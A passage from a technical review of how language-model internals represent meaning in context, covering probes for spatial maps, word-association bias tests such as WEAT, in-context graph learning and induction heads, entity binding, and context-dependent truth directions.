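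*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that Chen and colleagues tested only the match between the model's vectors and true geography. If a model relies on a distorted map, moving a city to its true location could make the model's answers worse, so accuracy is the wrong measure of whether the model uses the map.

Better probes have not settled whether models use the information that probes find. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovers the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained model. But the paper does not show that the model uses these coordinates. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a separate mechanism, which it calls a goal compass.

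### A parallel in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have run a similar transfer test on people. In *Semantic Representations during Language Comprehension Are Affected by Context* (Deniz, Tseng and colleagues, 2023), four people in a brain scanner read random single words, blocks of related words, separate sentences and whole stories, always one word at a time. Models that predict brain activity from word meanings did not generalize well to natural language when they were fitted on stimuli with little context. Context also changed which meanings particular parts of the brain responded to. Noise may explain some of the failure, because the brain's responses to single words were less repeatable than its responses to stories. A language model normally computes the same vector every time it gets the same input, so this kind of noise can't explain a failed transfer there. A follow-up, *Context Affects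 Model-to-Brain Alignment in Language Comprehension* (Negi and Deniz, 2025), tried to predict such brain responses from BERT's vectors. When people read single words, fixed word vectors did better than BERT's vectors computed with surrounding text, but not better than those computed without it. When people read sentences or stories, vectors from BERT's middle and late layers did better than fixed ones, provided that BERT had some context too.

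## Measuring social associations from word lists and from natural sentences

Research on social bias has relied heavily on single words. A researcher might measure how close the vectors for women's names are to the vectors for career words, and infer from this whether the model is biased against working women. Researchers first used this method on fixed word vectors and later applied it to transformers.

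### The word-embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the word-embedding association test (WEAT) in 2017. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people pair different concepts. WEAT uses two lists of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w,

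s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose s is 0.05 for "rose", 0.03 for "tulip", −0.03 for "wasp" and −0.05 for "maggot". The flower and insect averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.041, so d ≈ 1.9. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often the shuffled lists differ by more than the real ones.

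Dividing every s by 100 would leave d unchanged, so tiny differences in cosine can produce a large effect size. The formula can therefore still work when all the vectors share a large component, but not when outlier dimensions vary from word to word, as they do in GPT-2's last layer.

### Putting the words into a template

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted WEAT to models that produce vectors for whole sentences. They inserted each word into templates such as "This is a ..." and "... is here", which they designed to add as little meaning as possible. They also ran the words alone. These are some of the effect sizes, where GPT is the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2:

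| Test | Input | GloVe | GPT | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | word alone | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | template | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | word alone | 1.41 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| | template | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | word alone | 1.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
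| | template | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The flower test is a useful check because nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects. With isolated words, GPT and BERT scored only about 0.2 on it, which was not statistically significant. Since the method barely detects even this widely shared association, their similar scores for men's and women's names are not evidence that the models are unbiased.

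One test measured whether BERT associates women's names with incompetence more than men's. The effect size was −0.81 for isolated words, 0.39 for names in neutral template sentences and 1.17 for names in "... is an engineer". Only the last was significant, and it was no longer significant after May and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Still, a researcher could have used these scores to argue for opposite conclusions about BERT.

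May and colleagues had doubts about their own test. When the words were placed in template sentences, BERT's association of math with men and arts with women was significant (p = 0.00001), but the result for science and arts was not (p = 0.14). For GPT, the science result was significant (p = 0.0001) and the math result was not (p = 0.89). Since the two tests measure nearly the same stereotype, May and colleagues concluded that the models don't treat the words on a list as a single concept, and that the results may not hold for other words. They also suspected that the templates were less neutral than intended and that cosine was a poor measure for these models. They warned that the test can detect bias but can't show that a model has none.

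Bommasani and colleagues later objected to the templates. Models learn from meaningful sentences, so a sentence designed to mean almost nothing is an unusual input for them.

### Sampling natural sentences

Templates give one effect size per test. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced them with sentences from Reddit comments. They collected vectors for each test word in many sentences, picked one vector per word at random, and calculated the effect size, d. They repeated the draw and calculation 10,000 times for each test. Even 20 words with two sentences each give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations.

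To summarize the distribution, they took a weighted average:

combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (variance within sample i + variance between samples)

They did this once with sentences chosen at random for each model and once with the same sentences for all models:

| Test | BERT, random | BERT, same | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
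| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.94 | 0.54 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | −0.07 | 0.17 | −0.16 | −0.05 |

Changing the sentences more than halved BERT's career score and reversed the sign of its science score, although Guo and Caliskan describe the scores as stable. Using 1,000 draws instead of 10,000 had less effect, changing every score by less than 0.1.

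They also compared their distributions with the templated scores reported in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019). Each templated score looked like one draw from the distribution, so a single template isn't enough to tell whether its score is typical or unusual for the model.

Nearly all the combined effects had p-values below 10⁻³⁰, but with 10,000 draws, even a very small effect can be significant. In one of GPT's tests on names, an average effect of 0.01 was significant. The draws also vary the sentences but keep the same words, so a tiny p-value doesn't show that the result would hold for other names.

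Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of their four models, and suggest that general stereotypes weaken as vectors depend more on context. But GPT-2's scores also imply that it associates pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments. A measurement problem therefore seems a more likely explanation for its low bias scores than weaker stereotypes, especially since the vectors came from GPT-2's last layer.

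### Pleasant words in unpleasant contexts

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, tested the method on a property with a known answer. For each of 399 words, they calculated how much closer its vector was to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and correlated the results with human ratings of pleasantness. They placed the words in four kinds of context:

- a random Reddit comment
- the neutral template "This is ..."
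- a matching template, such as "It is very pleasant to think of ..." for a very pleasant word
- a conflicting template, such as "It is very unpleasant to think of ..." for the same word.

These are the correlations for GPT-2, which has 12 layers:

| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Neutral | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Matching | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
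| Conflicting | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

At layer 8, the random, neutral and conflicting contexts gave correlations within 0.01 of each other, so Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the vector there mostly reflects the word itself. Above layer 8, the context increasingly affects how pleasant the word appears. The layer where this begins depends on the model, and in RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, the four contexts gave different results from the first layer.

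For random and neutral contexts, Wolfe and Caliskan took the vectors of the pleasant and unpleasant reference words from the same kind of context as the word being scored, so the agreement at layer 8 does not show transfer from one kind of context to another.

The low scores at layer 12 came mostly from GPT-2's outlier dimensions, eight of which made up more than 80% of the vector's length. Wolfe and Caliskan corrected for this by subtracting the mean vector and removing the eight directions along which the vectors varied most. This restored most of the correlation with human ratings, and on eight of the ten original WEAT tests it also made GPT-2's associations more stereotypical. GPT-2's apparent lack of bias was therefore at least partly an artifact of a few large dimensions. However, some corrected scores, especially those for names, depended on how many directions Wolfe and Caliskan removed.

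Pleasantness is also unusually easy to read from words without context. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's vectors for words without context with human ratings of 44,728 words. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence (pleasantness) but only 0.23 for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is). The paper attributes the difference to arousal's dependence on the situation, which can't be determined from a single word.

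### Different formulas give different answers

Even with the same vectors, the choice of formula can reverse the result. Bommasani and colleagues applied several published formulas for measuring bias to averaged vectors from every layer of several models, testing 3,542 combinations of model, layer, social group, formula and word list. From layer 2 to layer 8 of BERT, religious bias increased under one formula, decreased under another and barely changed under a third.

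The formulas also disagreed about which models were more biased. These are the scores for gender bias in words for professions:

| Vectors | Average similarity to gendered words | Difference between male and female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 0.240 | 0.075 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.646 | 0.018 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.855 | 0.008 |

RoBERTa is the most biased of the three by the first measure and the least biased by the second. Much of this disagreement follows from the formulas. The first measure averages the cosines between professions and all the gendered words, without subtracting the male group from the female or vice versa. If every pair of words has a cosine of 0.85, the score is 0.85, even though "engineer" is as close to "woman" as to "man". The second measure subtracts one group from the other, so any similarity that all words share cancels out.

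This explanation is incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues also found different bias patterns in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, which were trained on the same text. A score from one layer of one model therefore can't be used to measure the biases in its training data.

### Do the scores predict behavior?

The link between vector scores and behavior was weak even for fixed word vectors, which don't change with context, so missing context can't be the reason. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased, then used them to train systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased pronoun system might, for example, fail to connect "she" with "the farmer". Across hundreds of trained systems, WEAT scores didn't reliably predict how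 much a system's errors differed between groups. A few setups showed a moderately high correlation, but most showed none or a negative one.

One reply is that the word lists didn't match the tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with words taken from the tasks. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to strongly with bias in the pronoun task, but little or not at all with bias in hate-speech detection. Even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

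Matching the test data to the task also matters for language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisits a bias measure that had correlated strongly with biased behavior when both used the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the measure was computed on a different dataset. A model's internal bias score may predict its behavior on similar text but not on other text. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews later studies and describes the evidence as mixed. It reports weak correlations in models trained further for a task and stronger ones in models that were only prompted.

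Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) defend controlled stimuli in *RPAM*, using probabilities instead of cosines. They give the model an unfinished sentence such as "These words are associated: rose and" and measure how likely each attribute word is to come next. They then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 across all the attribute words. This method reproduced all ten WEAT associations in three models. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 chat model, its results also correlated at 0.73 with the model's own ratings of how pleasant 398 words were.

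A short template can thus predict some of what a model does. But rating single words also gives the model almost no context, and most of the words didn't concern social groups. Human ratings, which don't require looking inside the model, predicted the model's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Word associations and decisions in current models

Many recent studies use prompts instead of vectors, which also works for models whose internals are not public. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used test by Bai and colleagues. The model gets a shuffled list of career and family words and writes "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The score is

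(share of career words paired with Ben) + (share of family words paired with Julia) − 1

so 0 means no overall preference and 1 a complete stereotype. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.7.

These tests can reveal associations that direct questions miss. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly. But when they sorted word lists, they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. Models also give more biased answers when a prompt names the language variety and the trait under study, according to earlier evidence cited in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026).

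*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether such associations affect decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of them linked to the upper class, and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the association test, each model saw only a surname and divided 100 points among possible answers about the person's university or school. Seven of the eight models gave significantly more points to high-status answers for elite surnames than for common ones. The gap was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In all eight models, elite surnames also scored higher than rare surnames with no particular status, so rarity alone can't explain the result.

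The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's surname was changed while the qualifications stayed the same. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three showed no clear advantage for elite names, though their results were less precise.

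Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated only weakly (0.20) with the effect on decisions. With so few models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, so this figure is weak evidence. Nearly all the effects were also close to zero, so the differences between them may be mostly noise. Better evidence comes from models with very strong associations, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, that treated applicants almost identically.

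Names can still matter. Abdullah X cites two 2024 studies in which applicants' names changed models' hiring decisions, in one of them even when the qualifications were identical. The Chilean applications also contained relevant evidence about each person, and a stereotype may have more influence when such evidence is missing. To find out whether a model discriminates in hiring, a researcher has to give it realistic applications and change the names.

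## Meanings that the context itself assigns

Models learn to associate words with stereotypes and pleasantness during training, so even a word's isolated representation can carry some trace of these associations. But a prompt can also give a word a meaning that it has nowhere in the training data. If a user writes that "bank" is a spy's code name, no probe can find this in the isolated representation of "bank". To study such meanings, researchers invent them, put them in a prompt and check whether the words' vectors change to match.

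### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), used familiar words as the points of a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Here is a small grid of the kind they used:

| apple | bird | car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| house | milk | plane |
| box | sand | sun |

Two words in the grid are neighbors if they sit side by side or one above the other. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbor, which might produce "apple bird milk sand sun plane". The model receives only this list, not the grid. Its task is to continue the walk, so after "apple" it should predict "bird" or "house".

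Words are placed at random, but each word's isolated representation is the same in every arrangement. Across many arrangements, a probe on isolated words can therefore do no better than chance at identifying which words are neighbors.

Park and colleagues arranged words in a 4-by-4 grid, a ring of 10 and a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbors instead of a walk. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers. They averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the averages differ most. Plotting the averages along the first two directions, or components, gives a flat map of the words.

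At layer 26, the map grew to resemble the grid as the text lengthened from 200 to 1,400 tokens. The words' usual meanings still had some influence in earlier layers. For one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

To measure the match without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

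energy = Σ over neighboring words of (distance between their vectors)²

If the vectors for the four words in the top left corner of the small grid form a square with sides of length 1, in the right order, each of the four pairs of neighbors contributes 1 and the energy is 4. If "bird" and "milk" trade places, two of those pairs lie across the diagonals, where the squared distance is 2, and the energy rises to 6. Energy also falls if all the vectors move closer together, so later studies divide it by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words. That sum is 8 here, which gives 0.5 for the right order and 0.75 for the wrong one.

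The energy fell as the text got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy here means the total probability the model gives to valid next words. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict the next word.

In a simple causal test, they also changed the last word's vector so that its first two components matched the average for a different word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% with no change and 16% with a random change. The directions that show the grid therefore have some influence on the output.

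New meanings don't always replace old ones. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two principal components at layer 21 still showed the normal order, and the third and fourth showed the shuffled one. With enough text, the model used the shuffled order instead of the normal one to predict the next word, but a probe for the normal order would probably still have worked.

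### A simpler explanation

The model may not need a grid at all. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that it could just remember which word followed which. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the circuit involved, which combines two kinds of attention head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the text A B C A B, where the model should predict C:

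1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C records that B came before it.
2. At the second B, an induction head looks for a position whose vector records a preceding B, and finds C.
3. The induction head copies C into the current vector, which makes C a likely prediction.

Once "apple bird" has occurred in the walk, the circuit can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors, so this recall always gives a valid answer.

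Arditi argues that the same circuit produces the map as a side effect. A previous-token head adds some information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a walk the preceding word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for word i becomes roughly

mixed vector of i = e(i) + average of e(j) over the neighbors j of i

where e(i) is the word's original vector. Suppose the nine words of the small grid start with vectors of length 1 at right angles, so that every pair has a cosine of 0. After mixing, "apple" is apple + ½ bird + ½ house, and "bird" is bird + ⅓ apple + ⅓ car + ⅓ milk. Their dot product is ⅓ + ½ ≈ 0.83, and their cosine is about 0.59. The cosine of "apple" and "milk", which are diagonal to each other, is 0.18, and that of "apple" and "sun", in opposite corners, is still 0. Similarity now reflects distance on the grid, although no step of the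 calculation worked out the grid as a whole. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a single round of mixing was enough for a clear 4-by-4 grid to appear.

To test the explanation in Llama 3.1 8B, Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads by how much they behaved like each kind of head on repeated random text, then switched off the top ones by setting their outputs to zero. These are the approximate accuracies on the 4-by-4 grid, where guessing among the 16 words gives 0.19:

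| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid visible in the vectors? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | no |

In the fourth row, the map remained clear while accuracy fell by more than half, so a clear map is not enough for good predictions. The model could still use the map, though, if the induction heads are the parts that read it.

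The two explanations make different predictions, which allow further tests:

| Test | If the model uses the map | If it only recalls pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erase the directions that show the grid | accuracy falls | accuracy stays high, unless recall needs the same directions |
| Ask about neighbors that never occurred together in the text | the model can infer the link | the model fails |
| Ask for the word two steps away | the model can work it out | the model fails |

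In a small replication that covers the first test, Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erasing three directions that showed the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random directions left it at 89.7%. The map therefore seems to be more than a side effect, but the erased directions probably also hold some of the information about preceding words that induction heads need. With the top 32 previous-token heads switched off, erasing the directions still lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%. The experiment used only one arrangement of one set of words.

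For the second test, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses a grid that is harder to infer from the words. Each point on a 4-by-4 grid produces one of four words at random, and some pairs of words from neighboring points never occur together in the context. The paper reports that the model can still infer these missing links. Exact recall of word pairs can't explain this, but a looser kind of recall might. Words from the same point have similar neighbors, so mixing would make their vectors similar, and an induction head might then match one to another.

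Park and colleagues had considered recall themselves. If the model needed to see a word only once, its accuracy after l tokens on a graph of n words would be about

1 − ((n − 1) / n)^l

or 64% after 50 tokens on a ring of 50 words. Instead, accuracy rose very slowly at first and then faster, and a version that required two sightings didn't fit either. This rules out perfect recall after one or two sightings, but real induction heads may need more repetition than that.

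Mixing also doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text, as Arditi points out. Having more occurrences to average over in a longer text doesn't explain it either, because Park and colleagues used only the last 50 tokens whether the text had 200 tokens or 1,400.

Recall probably explains most of the accuracy on this task, and mixing explains much of the map. Induction heads also matter in harder tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching them off reduced accuracy on hierarchical sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

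### A structure the model can't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the map for anything other than continuing the walk. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it affects how the model responds there, and "inert" if a researcher can read it but the model doesn't use it. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

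In their first experiment, they changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued it with a valid word when it began their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, followed by a request for the next word. The words' vectors matched the graph about equally well in both cases, so the models represented the graph even when they didn't use it. Induction circuits could explain the difference. In the user's message, a few formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the place where the model must answer, so an induction head at that place no longer has the last word as its current token.

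The second experiment covers the third test in the table. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down". On the small grid, the examples could be "apple → box" and "bird → sand", and the model would have to complete "car → ?" with "sun". Recalling pairs from the walk doesn't help, because "car" and "sun" never occur next to each other.

On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were only about 40% accurate, both for this rule and for moving one step. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had occurred next to the given word would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule but couldn't apply it to a grid they had to infer. The vectors of the words in the examples also matched the grid less well than the vectors of the same words in the walk. Longer walks didn't help. Lepori and colleagues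 suggest making the information available to earlier layers, which also helped with the fishing-rod and "bank" questions.

Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Current models are much more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### The same map along different directions

Adding solved problems to the prompt can make models use more of the structure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 of them before the two-step question. Each solved problem had its own walk, with the words in different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar prompt without success, but they used only three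 solved problems, all with the words in the same places.

Matsutani and colleagues then fitted probes to predict which words in the final walk were neighbors. The probes' AUROC was about the same with and without solved problems in the prompt, so the models represented the grid equally well in both cases. To check whether the models used this representation, the researchers repeatedly erased the directions that the probes found. This reduced the probability of the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was greater with solved problems, so the models relied more on the representation in that case. However, Matsutani and colleagues say that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out wrong answers.

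But a probe fitted on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them, even though the final walk was identical. The solved problems also shifted the vectors by a large common amount, but this shift was nearly at right angles to the probe's directions, so it barely changed the probe's scores and can't explain the failure. The directions that encode the grid must have changed too, as in the earlier rotation example.

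The transfer problem is therefore not limited to moving from isolated words to text. Here both prompts contained the same words in the same order, and only the earlier text differed. (Something similar can happen to truth directions over a conversation, the subject of the next section.)

### Which name goes with which city

Ordinary text also assigns roles to words. Given "Ann lives in Rome and Bo in Paris", a model has to track which name goes with which city, a task called entity binding. In a decoder, the vector at "Ann" can't draw on "Rome", because "Rome" comes later. The vector at "Rome" can draw on "Ann", but the model still needs a way to find that vector when someone asks about Ann.

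Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, called a binding ID. "Ann" and "Rome" share one ID, and "Bo" and "Paris" share another. To answer a question about Ann, the model looks for the city with the same ID as "Ann". They tested this mainly in LLaMA 30B, using passages that say two people each live in the capital of a country, such as France or Thailand, without naming the city.

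In their first test, applied to our sentence, they replaced the vectors at "Rome" with those at "Oslo" from "Cy lives in Oslo and Di in Cairo". They did this at every layer and kept the vectors of the other words fixed. The model then answered as if Ann lived in Oslo and Bo still lived in Paris. If the vectors at "Oslo" had encoded Cy as the resident, the model should have been unable to connect them with Ann. The vectors seem to contain the city and the fact that it belongs to the first pair, but no link to a particular name.

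The model might still have been using the words' positions in the text. To rule this out, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that the vectors of the two names, or of the two cities, effectively swapped positions. This hardly changed the model's answers.

To isolate the mark itself, they assumed that the model simply adds it to the word's vector:

vector of a city in pair k = (part for the city) + (mark for pair k)

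They averaged the vectors of cities (in their passages, countries) in second place over many passages and subtracted the average for those in first place. The parts for particular cities largely cancel, leaving

d = (mark for pair 2) − (mark for pair 1)

Adding d to the vector at "Rome" and subtracting it from the one at "Paris" should switch their marks without changing which cities they are. If the theory is right, the model should now place Ann in Paris and Bo in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt measured how often the model still gave the original answer:

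| Marks switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Those of the places | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Those of the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the last row, switching both sets of marks restores the original pairs, and the model gives the right answers again. This rules out that the change had broken the model. Replacing d with random vectors had almost no effect.

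There is stronger evidence that the model uses these marks than that it uses the word grid, because changing the marks reverses the model's answers as predicted. Marks taken from one task also worked in others, and every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families had them. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

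Probing "Ann" alone could not have revealed the marks. The mark depends on the pair, so "Ann" gets the first mark in one text and the second in another. If a lone name gets any mark, it is presumably the same one for every name, so a probe has no difference to detect. Averaging the vectors for "Ann" over many sentences doesn't help, because it blends their marks. Even in the full sentence, a probe for the city at "Ann" would fail, because the connection lies in the match between two vectors and can't be found by examining one word at a time.

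### Longer lists

With more pairs, a single kind of mark no longer explains the answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They compared three ways in which the model might find an answer:

- by the number of the clause, such as the second one in the list (positional)
- by the word in the question, such as the food that belongs with "Ann" (lexical)
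- by a direct pointer to the answer itself (reflexive).

The researchers used pairs of prompts to distinguish these possibilities. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If that vector means "second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

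The models used all three methods. In lists of 20 clauses, each linking three items instead of two, the clause number determined the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behavior, and the other two methods became more important. Many errors there fell on nearby clauses, as if the model had only an approximate position. A model that combined all three methods matched the real models' output probabilities with 95% agreement, and the findings also held when other text separated the clauses.

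The pointer is necessary because a decoder computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model can't search for a name whose vector contains information about pie, because it computed the vector for "Pete" before "pie" appeared. It first has to get a pointer to "Pete" from a later token.

Feng and Steinhardt studied short lists, where the clause number works well. A probe for the clause number fitted on texts with two people may therefore perform very well on such texts but miss much of what determines the answer in a text with twenty.

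## Truth directions that change during a conversation

A single word is neither true nor false, so research on how models represent truth starts with single sentences. Researchers fit linear probes to these sentences much as they do to words. The resulting truth direction can also fail in longer text, and in some conversations it ends up reversed, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true.

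### Finding the direction from lists of sentences

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones that name the wrong country. Its truth direction is the mean vector at the end of the true statements minus the mean for the false ones. Busigin and Pinter used the same kind of difference for split words. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), the probes worked well across several sets of statements. Moving a false statement's vector along the direction also made the model more likely to call the statement true.

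Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that two earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. They argued that a probe may detect any property that tends to accompany truth, such as whether most people believe the statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which defends truth directions, concedes that such probes may measure something other than truth.

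The failure on negated statements depends partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, these probes were almost perfect on other statements of the same form. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe would do this if it only detected whether the city and the country belong together, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but names a mismatched pair. From the middle layers on, the probes ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

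Even a short instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then fitted new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones in the early and middle layers.

### What a preceding sentence does

Schouten and colleagues tested how a truth probe responds to premises, sentences that support or contradict the statement being scored. In one example, the model reads that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. It then reads that "June" is the correct answer to a question about when New York has its shortest days. The premise effect is

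premise effect = (probability that the probe gives the statement after the premise) − (probability that it gives the statement alone)

These are the average probabilities for Llama 2 7B on school science questions, using logistic regression probes at their most accurate layers:

| Probe fitted on | Statement alone | After supporting premises | After contradicting premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
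| Statements without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Statements with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The first probe was fitted on statements without premises, yet adding premises moved its scores in the right direction. Irrelevant text also moved them. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the scores changed 1.04 times as much, on average, as with the real premises. With unrelated premises, they changed 0.90 times as much. Fitting on statements with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. A change in one statement's score is therefore weak evidence that the model has drawn a conclusion from the context.

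None of the probes, at any layer, classified statements as true or false better than chance while ignoring the premises. If the model represents the truth of each statement independently of context, these probes did not detect it.

They also intervened on the premises in Llama 2 13B. Shifting a premise's vectors towards "false" lowered the probability of the statements it supported, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of those it contradicted. The direction seems to play some part in how the model combines sentences. However, they measured the effect using the same direction they had used for the shift, not the model's answers.

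Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. For each statement, they subtracted the model's vector just before a false verdict from its vector just before a true one, once with relevant context and once without. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two difference vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers. Their directions were closest in the middle layers but never fully matched. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction more than context that agreed with it.

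### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of contexts that lead a model to behave differently, rather than premises that give it information about the statement. The main model studied was Gemma 3 27B, released in 2025.

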